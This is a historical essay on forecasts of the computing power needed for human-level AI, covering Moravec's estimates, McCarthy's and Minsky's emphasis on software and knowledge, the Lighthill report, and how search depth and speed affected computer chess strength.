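Moravec now expected $1,000 home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. He chose that price because a machine with human-like abilities would only make economic sense if it cost less than a human. The supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of the target, but he doubted anyone would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do what any person could do.

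Moravec's target had risen tenfold since 1988, but his date for a $1,000 machine could stay around 2030 because hardware had started improving faster. In *Power and Presence*, a chapter of his book *Robot*, Moravec (1998) put the doubling time of computing power at two years up to the 1970s, 18 months in the 1980s and one year in the 1990s. He repeated both the target and the date in his 2004 account.

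### Later estimates of the brain's computing power

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and measured computing power in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (a standard kind of arithmetic) per second. His preferred method starts from the 10^13 to 10^15 signals that cross the brain's synapses every second. He allowed 1 to 100 operations for the effect of each signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thought that simple models of when neurons fire and how they learn would probably fit within the same range. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed.

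Carlsmith also examined Moravec's retina method. His main objection was that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion. For example, it can anticipate where a moving object is going and adapt to different levels of light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which is 10,000 to 100,000 times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith gave these networks little weight, since they may use far more computing than the job requires. He also found that the brain is from a thousand to a million times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, synapses, volume, mass or energy use. Even if Moravec was right about the retina, the whole brain could need as little as 10^12 or as much as 10^15 operations a second.

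More recent work has not narrowed the range much. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) adopts 10^16 FLOP/s and reports that published estimates run from 10^15 to 10^17. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a higher estimate, from about 9 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18, partly because it assumes neurons could fire 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, much as Moravec did in 1976.

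Other recent figures are based on Carlsmith's 10^15. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses it unchanged, while the economic model in *GATE* (2025) raises it by a factor of 10 to 100 because the brain is so efficient.

Moravec's 10^14 is therefore on the low side but within the range people still consider reasonable. If the right figure is 10^15, his date would be about five years later at the long-run rate of improvement, or 10 to 16 years later at the slower rate that AI Impacts measured for 2011 to 2017.

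### What $1,000 and $10,000 buy

According to *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a V100 graphics processor cost about $10,000 in 2020 and could perform up to 10^14 FLOP/s, ten times the target Moravec had set in 1988. Moravec later remembered forecasting that the target would be reached at that price, around 2020 at the earliest.

Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5080, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $999. Nvidia rates it at about 5.6 × 10^13 operations a second in single-precision arithmetic, and about twice that in the lower precision that neural networks often use. At that price, $10,000 buys ten cards, which together reach about 10^15 operations a second at lower precision, the figure Carlsmith thought was probably enough.

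| Forecast made | Operations per second | Price | Forecast date | What hardware delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 10^12 (a million PDP-10s) | $1 million | About 1986 | About 1.7 × 10^12 per $1 million by 2004 |
| 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million | Before 2010 | More than 10^13 for about $6 million by 2004 |
| 1988 | 10^13 | $1,000 | By 2030 | 5.6 × 10^13 for $999 in 2025 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 | Before 2030 | 5.6 × 10^13 to 1.1 × 10^14 for $999 in 2025 |

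The 1976 forecast was much too early, but the hardware forecasts of 1988 and 1998 were good, and allowing for inflation would make them look slightly better. The comparison slightly favors modern hardware, because a graphics card needs a computer around it and reaches its rated speed only on work it can split into many identical calculations. Moravec had general-purpose computers in mind.

Memory is much further behind. The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes, about 6,000 times less than the 100 million megabytes that Moravec thought a human-equivalent machine would need. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found that memory and the connections between processors, not raw processing power, are now the main hardware limits on simulating the brains of mammals. But an AI system, unlike a simulation, doesn't have to reproduce the brain's internal workings.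 The largest artificial networks have 10^11 to 10^12 adjustable connection strengths, according to *Hostages*, at least a hundred times fewer than the brain has synapses, so one byte per synapse may be far more memory than a useful system needs.

All these dates are for hardware that could run a human-equivalent program if one existed. Moravec knew that someone still had to develop the software, but he argued in a reply that Carlsmith quotes that "computer power is the pacing factor for AI". Carlsmith objected that training a capable program takes far more computing than running it. Moravec's 1976 forecast included no computing for training, but by 1998 he had partly allowed for it, suggesting that manufacturers might train robots' programs on supercomputers a thousand times as powerful as the machines inside the robots.

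## The view that existing computers were fast enough

John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, read the essay on raw power and typed about a page of replies. The file, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), carries the date May 29, 1976, the same month as the essay. Moravec later remembered McCarthy as one of the colleagues who thought existing computers were fast enough, but the comments are more qualified than that:

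- Faster computers might not be sufficient. McCarthy saw no guarantee that the ideas AI then had would produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for.
- They might not be necessary either. McCarthy thought that the computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence if people programmed them well enough, "and perhaps human-level vision".
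- They might still be the quickest way. He granted that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase".

These claims are compatible, because a program that would make a PDP-10 intelligent might exist and people might still find it sooner with a much faster machine. McCarthy's concession brings him fairly close to Moravec, whose analogy with aircraft was also about reaching the goal sooner. They disagreed more sharply about what researchers would run on the faster machine. Moravec thought researchers already had brute-force solutions to most AI problems, and McCarthy called this "simply false".

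McCarthy gave no argument for his claim that existing computers were enough, but another of his comments suggests one. Moravec had written that nearly all animals have networks of neurons, and took this as a sign that such networks have overwhelming advantages. McCarthy called this a fallacy, because evolution can't reach every design that an engineer could, though he added that he might have misunderstood the point. The same objection applies to Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed for intelligence, since the brain may have far more than the minimum.

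Moravec believed that brains were efficient, because surplus neurons use up an animal's energy and the small circuits that biologists had traced looked cleverly arranged. That is some evidence that brains don't waste neurons, but neither man had evidence about whether a completely different method could do the same work with a millionth of the computing.

### The slow demonstration

McCarthy also used Moravec's own numbers against him. With a thousand operations for each picture and 160 seconds for each operation on a KA-10, processing one picture completely would take

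1,000 × 160 = 160,000 seconds

or about 44 hours. McCarthy reckoned that the newer KL-10 would need 32,000 seconds, just under nine hours. He pointed out that Moravec had already used several times 160,000 seconds of computer time. If a brute-force solution to vision existed, somebody could start the program in the evening and look at the result in the morning.

Even these times are probably too long, because they assume the program applies every operation to every part of the picture. Moravec had allowed for skipping unnecessary work, which reduced his total by a factor of 16 after rounding. McCarthy wanted a larger reduction. A factor of 16 would cut the time to under three hours on a KA-10 and about 33 minutes on a KL-10.

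The test works because a slow computer gives the same answer as a fast one running the same program. A robot can't drive if it needs nine hours to process each picture, but a program can spend nine hours on a single photograph. Slow hardware could explain why no robot saw as well as a person in real time, but it couldn't explain why computers failed to interpret even one photograph as well as a person, because researchers had no program that could do it at any speed.

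By Moravec's count, a PDP-10 had about 9.4 million bits of main memory. A million-pixel picture at nine bits per pixel would have filled nearly all of it, leaving almost no room for the program. The computer would have had to keep moving pieces of the picture to and from disk, so the run would have taken longer than McCarthy's figure, but it would still have finished.

McCarthy's test is a strong argument against the claim that brute-force solutions were already known, but Moravec kept that claim in the 1978 version of his essay.

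The same version contains the best available reply, although Moravec didn't present it as an answer to McCarthy. The test needs a finished program, and programmers get to a finished program by running many unfinished ones. Suppose that each trial takes 30 pictures, in line with the tens that Moravec needed, and that finding a good method takes 1,000 trials. Both numbers are only for illustration, but with McCarthy's running times they give:

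| Computer | One picture | One trial | 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| KA-10 | 44 hours | 56 days | 152 years |
| KL-10 | 9 hours | 11 days | 30 years |
| A million times faster than the KA-10 | 0.16 seconds | 5 seconds | 80 minutes |

A KL-10 could then be fast enough to run a vision program but far too slow for anyone to develop it. This explains how slow computers could have kept researchers from finding a method. But it is inconsistent with the claim that they already had one, because a known solution doesn't need a thousand trials. It also doesn't show that the trials would succeed, since experiments only help people who are changing roughly the right things. Researchers could also have tried many ideas on smaller pictures, which would have shortened the wait.

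In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), McCarthy said he had proposed time-sharing in the 1950s because an AI researcher at a terminal spends most of the time thinking about what the program has just done, and an expensive machine should serve other people meanwhile. Moravec, by contrast, had to wait for the computer, often for hours.

McCarthy and Moravec worked on different problems, which probably explains much of the difference in their views. McCarthy was trying to express common sense in mathematical logic, where the hard part is deciding what to write down. Moravec was processing pictures, and a computer has to work through a great many numbers to interpret one.

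McCarthy thought speed mattered and wanted better computers, but he didn't think that a lack of speed was what kept AI from human-level intelligence. In the same interview, he recalled a program that proved that the first player can always win a version of the board game kalah with three stones in each pit. The program's results suggested that the same was true with four, five or six stones, but the laboratory's PDP-1 was not powerful enough to prove it. His laboratory later moved to a PDP-6, a PDP-10 and then a KL-10.

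### Turing and the shortage of programs

This view predates AI as a field. Turing (1950) called the problem of getting a machine to play the imitation game "mainly one of programming". He expected to need more storage but probably not more speed, because the parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster. He regarded this difference as a margin of safety.

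Turing also estimated the labor. He could write about a thousand binary digits of program a day, so sixty people working for fifty years would produce

60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 billion digits

which is about the storage he thought the game required. This assumed that they never had to throw anything away. Turing wanted a quicker method and suggested writing a program that resembled a child's mind, then teaching it. The shortage of programmers thus led him to machine learning, which later turned out to need a great deal of computing.

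His margin of safety is much smaller than it looks, because the neurons in a brain all work at once, while a computer of 1950 did essentially one thing at a time. If the computer spends one step on each neuron, being a thousand times faster than a neuron lets it keep up with only about a thousand of them, the number Moravec's essay gives for slugs and worms.

Turing had a partial answer. He believed that the higher kinds of thinking use only a very small fraction of the brain's storage and that most of the rest holds visual impressions. His storage estimate was for playing the imitation game "at any rate against a blind man". McCarthy was similarly cautious in 1976, putting "perhaps" before human-level vision. Both were least confident about vision, the area where Moravec had his best evidence.

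McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed the summer workshop that gave AI its name. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, they accepted that the computers of the day might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions. But they thought the main obstacle was that nobody could write programs that took full advantage of those machines.

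On Nordhaus's figures, computer price-performance improved about 2,700-fold between 1955 and 1975, yet McCarthy's diagnosis hardly changed. He could reasonably have argued that if hardware had been the main problem, that improvement should have brought human-level AI visibly closer. Moravec could have replied that the improvement still fell far short of what he thought AI needed.

Moravec gave a less flattering explanation for why his colleagues had stopped worrying about hardware. He wrote that many early researchers suspected their computers were much too small, but later stopped discussing it, partly out of wishful thinking and partly because they feared that AI would look impractical and lose funding. The Dartmouth proposal supports his claim about the early suspicions. The rest is a guess about motives, and it fits McCarthy's 1976 comments poorly, since they were a technical reply to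 a student's essay and not an appeal for money.

### Knowledge as the scarce resource

Marvin Minsky, who had founded MIT's AI group with McCarthy, and his colleague Seymour Papert were more specific about what programs lacked. Their *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* (1970) contrasted two views of how to improve a program that fails on hard problems. On the "power theory", the program needs more computational power, whether from new kinds of computers or from better methods of search and deduction. On the "knowledge theory", it needs better ways to express and use what people know. Minsky and Papert said that nobody held either theory in its extreme form, but they clearly preferred the second.

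Minsky and Papert drew part of their evidence from theorem-proving programs. These worked reasonably well when someone had carefully restricted the facts they started from. With fewer restrictions, the number of possible deductions exploded, and the programs ground to what Minsky and Papert called "an exponential stop".

Their best example was a children's story. A fox sees a crow with a piece of meat and asks it to sing, saying that it has a lovely voice. The crow sings and drops the meat. A child who understands the story can say whether the fox really thought the crow had a lovely voice. To answer, a program needs to know about flattery, and before that it needs to know that people sometimes speak for reasons other than telling the truth. Simplifying the English doesn't help, and neither does faster deduction, because a program can't deduce what flattery is from unrelated facts.

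Minsky and Papert were convinced that fewer than a million statements would let a powerful intelligence find its way around the real world. Turing's billion binary digits would allow 1,000 for each statement, enough for about 125 characters of ordinary text. A billion digits is roughly a hundred times the main memory of a PDP-10, but that is a modest requirement compared with a million-fold increase in speed. If they were right, the main obstacle would be the many years of work needed to write the statements and find out how to organize them.

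Minsky and Papert's figure for the amount of knowledge needed was a guess, and Minsky later raised it. In an interview with the Boston broadcaster WGBH in about 1990, he said a program might need to know a hundred thousand things to talk to a small child. He put the common-sense knowledge that everybody shares at about ten million items, ten times the limit he and Papert had suggested twenty years earlier.

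By the mid-1970s many researchers shared the emphasis on knowledge. In *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, Ira Goldstein and Papert wrote that the field had moved from a power-based strategy to a knowledge-based one, after a decade in which uniform search had proved hopelessly inefficient on complex problems. Moravec was arguing for more computing power while the field was turning away from that strategy.

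The knowledge theory also had practical successes. In the WGBH interview, Minsky described a program that his student James Slagle wrote in about 1960 to solve the symbolic integrals in first-year calculus. It had about a hundred rules, including some for recognizing when a problem was getting too complicated and trying something else. It got an A on an MIT exam. Because a hundred good rules could achieve this on a 1960 computer, it was reasonable to think that better rules mattered more than better computers.

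Expert systems extended the idea to professional work. To build one, programmers interviewed specialists and turned what they learned into rules. *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007) gives the example of MYCIN, a 1974 program that diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood. It did better than medical students or practicing doctors, as long as its users kept its limitations in mind. MYCIN had concepts for bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but none for patients, doctors, hospitals or death.

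Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded two companies selling AI software, became a prominent advocate of this approach. He and the science writer Pamela McCorduck made the case in a book for a wide audience. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books mocked their first claim as the discovery that a computer works better in a subject if it knows something about that subject. The claim sounds obvious when put that way, but many earlier programs had relied on general methods of search and deduction, with very little knowledge of any particular subject.

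Expert systems showed that existing computers could do useful work in narrow fields, but not that the same method would lead to a child's common sense. Minsky himself doubted that it would, because he thought everyday understanding uses many different ways of representing the world at once, while each expert system used only one.

More generally, the knowledge argument shows that programs lacked knowledge they needed, but not that computers were fast enough. People can supply that knowledge by writing it down or by building a program that learns it from examples, and learning takes computing power. The shortage of knowledge may therefore have resulted from a shortage of hardware.

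### What Minsky said about hardware

Minsky himself didn't quite claim that existing computers were fast enough. In the WGBH interview he expected desktop computers to perform ten billion operations a second by 2000 or 2010, a hundred times as many as the small machines he thought would soon be on sale. He wouldn't have been surprised if that was enough hardware to simulate everything a human brain does, though he allowed that it might take another ten or twenty years and thought the exact date hardly mattered. His figure was a thousandth of the ten trillion operations a second that Moravec had estimated in *Mind Children*.

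When Minsky was asked what he would do with unlimited resources, he joked that he would duplicate himself, stay at home and think. He wanted more people to work on programs that combined several ways of representing knowledge, which he said nobody was doing, and he had no interest in a big project.

Minsky had come to this view partly through computer vision, which had convinced Moravec of the opposite. At MIT in the 1960s, several people wrote programs to find toy blocks in a picture. One program might find three blocks out of ten and another five, but they found different blocks. He concluded that researchers should stop looking for one very good program, keep ten fairly good ones, and write another program to decide which to trust in each situation.

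This supports McCarthy's view, because the separate programs had problems that a faster computer wouldn't have fixed. But running ten programs takes about ten times as much computing as running one, so even Minsky's remedy would have been easier to try on Moravec's machine.

Minsky accepted that time could limit some methods. In an interview for Web of Stories, he said that programs that imitate Darwinian evolution don't have the billions of years that evolution took to produce the human brain. He took this as a reason to look for better theories, though Moravec might have seen it as a reason to want faster computers.

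In the 2008 handout *2001 is Past, but where is Hal?*, Minsky observed that no program could tell a dog from a cat. He again proposed large bodies of common-sense knowledge and several ways of thinking as the remedy. Within about five years, neural networks trained on large collections of labeled photographs could reliably tell dogs from cats without anyone having to write down the difference. The networks did need knowledge, as Minsky had said, but they got it from examples and a lot of computing.

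### McCarthy's view thirty years later

McCarthy still held this view in 2007, when computers were much faster. In his introduction for general readers, he wrote that, in his opinion, the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He acknowledged that others thought AI needed both faster computers and new ideas.

McCarthy based this opinion on the principle that if people are better than computers at a task, or if computers need a great deal of computation to match them, then the programmers don't understand the mental mechanisms needed to do the task efficiently. Chess programs, for example, had reached grandmaster level, but he thought they did so by substituting computation for understanding, and that better-designed programs would one day play as well with far less of it. Programs for the board game Go were still very bad, and McCarthy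 thought this was because a player has to divide a Go position into parts, analyze them separately and then work out how they interact.

In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, using neural networks, search and a very large amount of computing. Under McCarthy's principle, this shows that its designers still didn't understand Go well enough to do it with much less computing. The principle may be right, but no program that succeeds through heavy computation could count against it. Minsky had reasoned similarly about neural networks in the WGBH interview, saying that if a network learned to do something, the problem was probably easier than people had thought.

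The best evidence for McCarthy's view would be a program with human-level abilities running on a 1970s computer, but nobody has produced one. Hobbyists have run very small language models on home computers from the 1980s and 1990s, and a rough calculation suggests that a PDP-10 could have run one too. Its main memory held 262,144 numbers, enough for a network with about 260,000 connection strengths. Such a network needs about two arithmetic operations per connection to produce each word or piece of a word. That is roughly half a million operations, which would take a KA-10 a matter of seconds. Networks of about this size can write very simple children's stories.

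This supports McCarthy slightly, because it means the computers of 1976 could have run at least one interesting kind of program that nobody then knew how to write. But the largest networks today have roughly a million times as many connections, and a network that can manage a simple story is far from human-level intelligence. The small models also depend on modern computers, which were used to find their connection strengths through training.

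## Why a million-fold speed-up seemed to help little with search

The arithmetic behind Minsky and Papert's "exponential stop" was also the best technical reason to expect little from faster computers.

### How much further a faster computer can look

A search program tries every permitted step from its starting point, then every step that could follow each of those, and so on. With b choices at each step, looking d steps ahead means examining about b^d possibilities.

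A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. Chess programmers measure search depth in plies, where a ply is one move by one player. Looking one ply ahead means examining about 35 positions, two plies about 1,225, and four about 1.5 million.

A computer that is S times faster can examine S times as many positions in the same time, so it can search deeper by

extra plies = log S / log b

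With a branching factor of 35, a million-fold speed-up adds 3.9 plies to the search depth, or about two more moves by each player. A billion-fold speed-up adds 5.8. Each extra ply takes about five doublings of speed, so if hardware speed doubles every two years, a program gains one ply about every ten years.

Moravec said that most AI problems have a brute-force solution. In chess, it is to follow every line of play to the end of the game. For a game of 40 moves a side, that means searching about 10^123 positions, and a computer a million times faster would still take as long as the slower one would take to search 10^117. Chess programs therefore stop after a few plies and score the positions they reach with an evaluation function, a formula that adds up features such as the pieces each side has left.

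Alpha-beta pruning let programs search deeper on the same computer by skipping moves that couldn't affect their choice. Suppose a program has established that one move keeps the game level. It then examines a second move and finds that the opponent's first reply captures the program's queen for nothing. The second move is already worse than the first, so the program can skip the other 34 replies.

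The saving depends on the order in which the program looks at moves. If it always tries the worst ones first, it saves nothing. If it always tries the best ones first, it needs roughly the square root of the usual number of positions, so an eight-ply search takes about 3 million positions instead of 2.3 trillion. Each ply then multiplies the work by about 6 instead of 35, which doubles the extra depth that a given speed-up buys:

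| Speed-up | Extra plies, full search | Extra plies, alpha-beta at its best |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 1,000-fold | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| Million-fold | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| Billion-fold | 5.8 | 11.7 |

Good programs got close to the best case. *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995) put the average speed-up needed to search an extra ply at six-fold.

### The Lighthill report

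In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI grants, and researchers at Edinburgh wanted a PDP-10 computer. The Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, for an independent opinion. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The *Lighthill Report* (1973) found that most of them were disappointed with the previous 25 years, and singled out one general cause, the failure to recognize the implications of the combinatorial explosion.

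Lighthill meant that the number of ways to combine facts grows explosively with the number of facts. For example, n facts form 2^n possible groups. A program that had to consider every group could handle only 20 more facts on a computer a million times faster. In theorem proving, he wrote, the explosion had been "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

Lighthill applied the same argument to the most admired AI program of the time, written by Terry Winograd of MIT, which conversed in English about colored blocks on a simulated table top. A large computer had been just powerful enough for a slow conversation about the blocks. Lighthill expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to extend the method to a much wider subject.

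In one of four comments the Council published alongside Lighthill's report, the psychologist Stuart Sutherland called the combinatorial explosion Lighthill's only serious argument against basic AI research, but said that people in the field had known about it for years. He added that the subject would be dull if a computer could be intelligent just by crunching through huge searches. McCarthy replied separately in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He wrote that AI researchers had recognized the problem from the beginning, though some had briefly been too optimistic about theorem proving.

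These replies proposed handling the explosion with heuristics, rules of thumb that tell a program where to look first. None suggested that faster computers would overcome it. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who mostly agreed with Lighthill, illustrated heuristics with the rule of going to London first when traveling from Cambridge to Edinburgh. The rule sometimes fails, but it saves the traveler from considering every road out of Cambridge.

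Lighthill thought heuristics counted against AI because the intelligence in them came from the programmer. Sutherland replied that working out how to express and use such knowledge was a large part of the field's purpose. They also disagreed about whether any general principles were left to discover once the programmer had supplied the knowledge. Needham pointed to one, a theorem by Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael about a program that always extends the route with the lowest total of distance covered and estimated distance remaining. The program is certain to find the shortest route if the estimates are never too high. Needham doubted that there were many more principles like this to find.

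Lighthill's argument was sound against programs that search without guidance, but by 1973 hardly anyone was defending those. It couldn't show how far good heuristics would reduce the number of choices. Sutherland said that nobody could yet know this for programs with a lot of knowledge, and that Lighthill's pessimism was almost an act of faith. According to the introduction to an online edition of the report, this pessimism led British academics and funders to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade.

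Some researchers had written to Lighthill predicting machines more intelligent than people by 2000, and he suggested that readers look at the state of computer chess to help decide whether to believe them. A computer could calculate far faster than a person, but chess has so many possible positions that speed might not be decisive. After 25 years of work, the best programs played like experienced club players, and masters beat them easily.

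McCarthy also doubted that more search would be enough. He expected that, to play chess at master level, a program would have to recognize patterns in a position and break it into smaller problems. He had bet £250 that a computer would do better by 1978.

### What extra depth bought in chess

Chess ratings can measure how much searching deeper improves a program's play. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them, counting a draw as half a win. The United States Chess Federation groups most players into classes 200 points wide, and masters start at 2200.

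One of the first good tests came from Chess 4.5, a program written by David Slate and Larry Atkin at Northwestern University. In July 1976 it entered a tournament in California, unchanged from the year before but running on a more powerful computer. Frey reports in *CHESS 4.5* that it won all five games against people rated between 1693 and 1784. This surprised Slate and Atkin as much as anyone, since they had thought it was about Class C (1400 to 1599). In February 1977 it won the Minnesota Open against stronger opponents, this time on a Control Data Cyber 176.

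Moravec cited the Minnesota result in the 1978 version of his essay and put the Cyber at about 20 times the speed of earlier chess computers. Hsu and colleagues say it was ten times as fast as the program's usual machine and made the program more than 200 points stronger. With alpha-beta at its best, a speed-up of 10 to 20 times adds only 1.3 to 1.7 plies, so even a small increase in depth seemed to add a lot of playing strength. The exact gain is uncertain, because Frey also reports that Slate and Atkin rated the program at about 1800 in early 1976, well above Class C.

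The program did even better against people at fast chess. In September 1977 a slightly improved version beat Michael Stean, a grandmaster, in a game where it averaged seven seconds a move. Partway through, Stean said, "This computer is a genius." The search formula helps to explain the program's strength at this speed. Cutting its thinking time sixteen-fold, from about 80 seconds a move to 5, reduces its search depth by only about a ply and a half, while having to play that fast probably hurts a person's play much more.

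At normal speed, strong players could still exploit the program's inability to plan far ahead. David Levy, an international master, beat it in April 1977. He beat it again in 1978 and so won a bet with McCarthy, Papert and others that no computer would beat him by then.

Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories measured the value of searching deeper more directly. He and his colleague Joe Condon had built Belle, a computer with special circuits for chess. Thompson had Belle play against a version of itself that differed only in how deep it searched.

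*A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) describes two rounds of these experiments. In the first, published in 1982, each version from three to seven plies played 20 games against the version one ply deeper. The four-ply version beat the three-ply version by 16 points to 4, which corresponds to about 240 rating points. The average gain was 246 rating points per ply. In the second, published in 1983, every version from four to nine plies played 20 games against every other version, and the average gain was 217 rating points per ply.

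Twenty games are too few to measure such a gain accurately. By Heinz's method, a score of 15 out of 20 is consistent with a true difference of about 40 to 480 points. But other researchers repeated the experiment with their own programs and got averages between 195 and 232 points per ply. All of these figures may overstate the gain against people, since nobody knows how well rating differences between versions of one program carry over to other opponents.

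Thompson's results also suggested that the gain shrank beyond about eight plies. If so, chess programs might have leveled off below the best human players however fast their computers became. Hsu and colleagues found that this didn't happen when faster machines appeared. Their machine, Deep Thought, played much better than Belle's results predicted for its speed. They weren't sure why, but one possible reason is that later programs were more selective about which lines they searched more deeply.

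Heinz later showed that the gain does shrink, at least for one program. He ran 14,650 games between versions of Fritz 6, a strong commercial program, with at least 1,050 games in each match. Going from six plies to seven was worth 169 points, but going from eleven to twelve was worth only 84. As the depth increased, the deeper version drew more often, presumably because a stronger opponent makes fewer mistakes to exploit, but it didn't lose more often.

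The gain seems to be smaller still for recent programs. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* describes a 100-game match between two copies of Stockfish, a modern program. Doubling the thinking time added 14 points, compared with the usually quoted 70, although 100 games give only a rough estimate. The gain was much larger at very low levels of computing.

### Forecasts based on speed

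In 1957 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. This was the best-known early forecast of computer chess, and it didn't use a rate of improvement. It was thirty years too early, and in 1966 the best program played only at the level of a weak amateur.

In 1978 James Gillogly and Monroe Newborn separately published the first attempts to relate a chess program's rating to its computing power. Newborn suggested that each doubling of speed added about 100 points. Thompson later recalled calculating in the early 1980s that a search of 12 or 13 plies would be enough to compete for the world title.

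Hsu and colleagues used the same approach to decide how fast a computer needed to be to beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, who had easily defeated Deep Thought in 1989:

1. Kasparov's rating was about 350 points higher than Deep Thought's. He had also studied the computer's earlier games, which they thought could be worth another 200, so the gap was 550 points.
2. At about 200 points per ply, the computer would need three more plies.
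3. Each ply needed a six-fold speed-up, and three of them needed 6 × 6 × 6 = 216.
4. Deep Thought examined about 700,000 positions a second, so its successor would need at least 150 million.

The successor was Deep Blue, which won its 1997 match against Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½. It could examine about 200 million positions a second when the position was quiet, and averaged 126 million in its longer searches, so the forecast, published two years before the match, was close. Thompson's estimate of the depth also looks accurate, since the Deep Blue team described 12-ply searches that followed some lines to about 36 plies.

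But speed doesn't fully explain the result. An earlier version of Deep Blue averaged about 100 million positions a second and lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996. The increase to 126 million in 1997 added only about an eighth of a ply, or roughly 25 rating points. Better chess knowledge, preparation and luck probably mattered more in the second match. The designers had worked hard on that knowledge, and the evaluation function took up two-thirds of each new chess chip. This partly supports Lighthill, who had said that the intelligence in a chess program came from the people who wrote its evaluation function.

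The rules can also be tested over a longer period. Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, charted the rise in computer chess ratings from 800 in 1956 to more than 2700 in 1997, a gain of about 1,900 points. He estimated that computers could by then explore ten million times as many sequences of moves.

| Rule | Gain predicted for a ten-million-fold increase | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| Newborn: 100 points per doubling | 2,300 points | About 1,900 points |
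| 200 points per ply, six-fold speed-up per ply | 1,800 points | About 1,900 points |

Both predictions are fairly good, but the comparison makes the rules look a little more accurate than they are, because the actual gain includes improvements in software. Speed alone must have contributed less than 1,900 points.

Predicting when a computer would win was harder than predicting how fast it would have to be, because the date also depended on when the builders finished the machine. The Deep Blue team hoped to have a computer with 1,000 chess processors ready by 1992, but missed that date. Human players could also underestimate progress, as Kasparov did in 1988 when he said that no computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000. Deep Thought beat one that same year.

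After the 1997 match, Levy (1997) reviewed two decades of predictions and compared them with two extrapolations, one based on positions examined per second and the other on the average yearly rating gain. He concluded that Deep Blue was one of the four best players in the world, but didn't rank it clearly above Kasparov.

### When faster search is enough

The argument that faster hardware helps little is correct when the algorithm is fixed, the work grows exponentially, and a partial answer is worthless. Suppose a theorem-proving program has ten possible deductions at each step and can search ten steps deep. A million-fold speed-up lets it search sixteen steps deep. If the shortest proof takes forty steps, the program still won't find it. Lighthill was right that computers couldn't become fast enough to make programs like this work.

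Chess search grows exponentially too, but a program doesn't need to search to the end of the game. Each extra ply improves its chances of choosing a good move, and it only has to choose better moves than a person does. Each ply multiplies the computation by about six, so a million-fold speed-up adds 7.7 plies. If each ply adds 200 rating points, the program gains about 1,500 points, enough to take a Class C amateur past any human player. Even if later plies add only half as much, the gain is very large. People who saw little benefit in the speed-up had calculated the extra depth correctly but hadn't considered how much it would improve play.

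The formula also treats b as constant, but programmers could reduce it. A full search of 12 plies examines about 3 × 10^18 positions. Alpha-beta pruning that reduces b to about six cuts this to about 2 billion, so at this depth it helps more than a billion-fold speed-up. This supports McCarthy's view that better programs mattered more than better computers. But a smaller b also makes faster computers more useful, because each speed-up then adds more depth.

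Dividing a problem into stages can help even more. Moravec gave this answer to the combinatorial explosion in his essay, though he was discussing how evolution and engineers design things, not how programs search. A plan of 20 steps with ten choices at each step has 10^20 possible versions. If a program can divide the plan into four stages of five steps and solve each stage separately, it has to examine only 100,000 versions of each stage, or 400,000 in all. Moravec expected a design found in stages to be less efficient than the best possible one, but far quicker to find. The method depends on finding stages that barely affect one another.

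Finally, some of the work in AI doesn't grow exponentially. In the vision program that Moravec and McCarthy argued about, the work was proportional to the number of operations and the size of the picture, so a computer a million times faster would have finished it in a millionth of the time. The same is true of training a neural network of a given size on a given number of examples.

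## Why AI laboratories saw little of the growth

Chess programs improved with each new generation of computers, but most AI researchers of the 1970s and 1980s had no faster computer to move to. Moravec recalled in 2004 that the machines available to AI workers had stayed at about 1 MIPS for the twenty years before 1974 and for another fifteen after. Exponential growth made computers of that speed cheaper, but a researcher using them could see no improvement in a program's running time. AI laboratories used million-dollar computers in the 1970s, and by the mid-1980s a workstation with the same power cost tens of thousands of dollars.

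### The 1 MIPS plateau

Moravec's dates are loose, since no computer of 1954 came close to 1 MIPS. The charts he drew around 2000 start the plateau in 1960 and end it in 1990. The specifications of machines that AI researchers used fit that fairly well:

| Machine | Period | Approximate price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 7090 | 1960s | $3 million | 50,000 to 100,000 floating-point operations a second |
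| PDP-10 (KA-10) | From 1967 | $500,000 | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Lisp machine | Early 1980s | $100,000 | Just over 1 MIPS |
| Workstation | Late 1980s | $10,000 | 1 MIPS or somewhat more |
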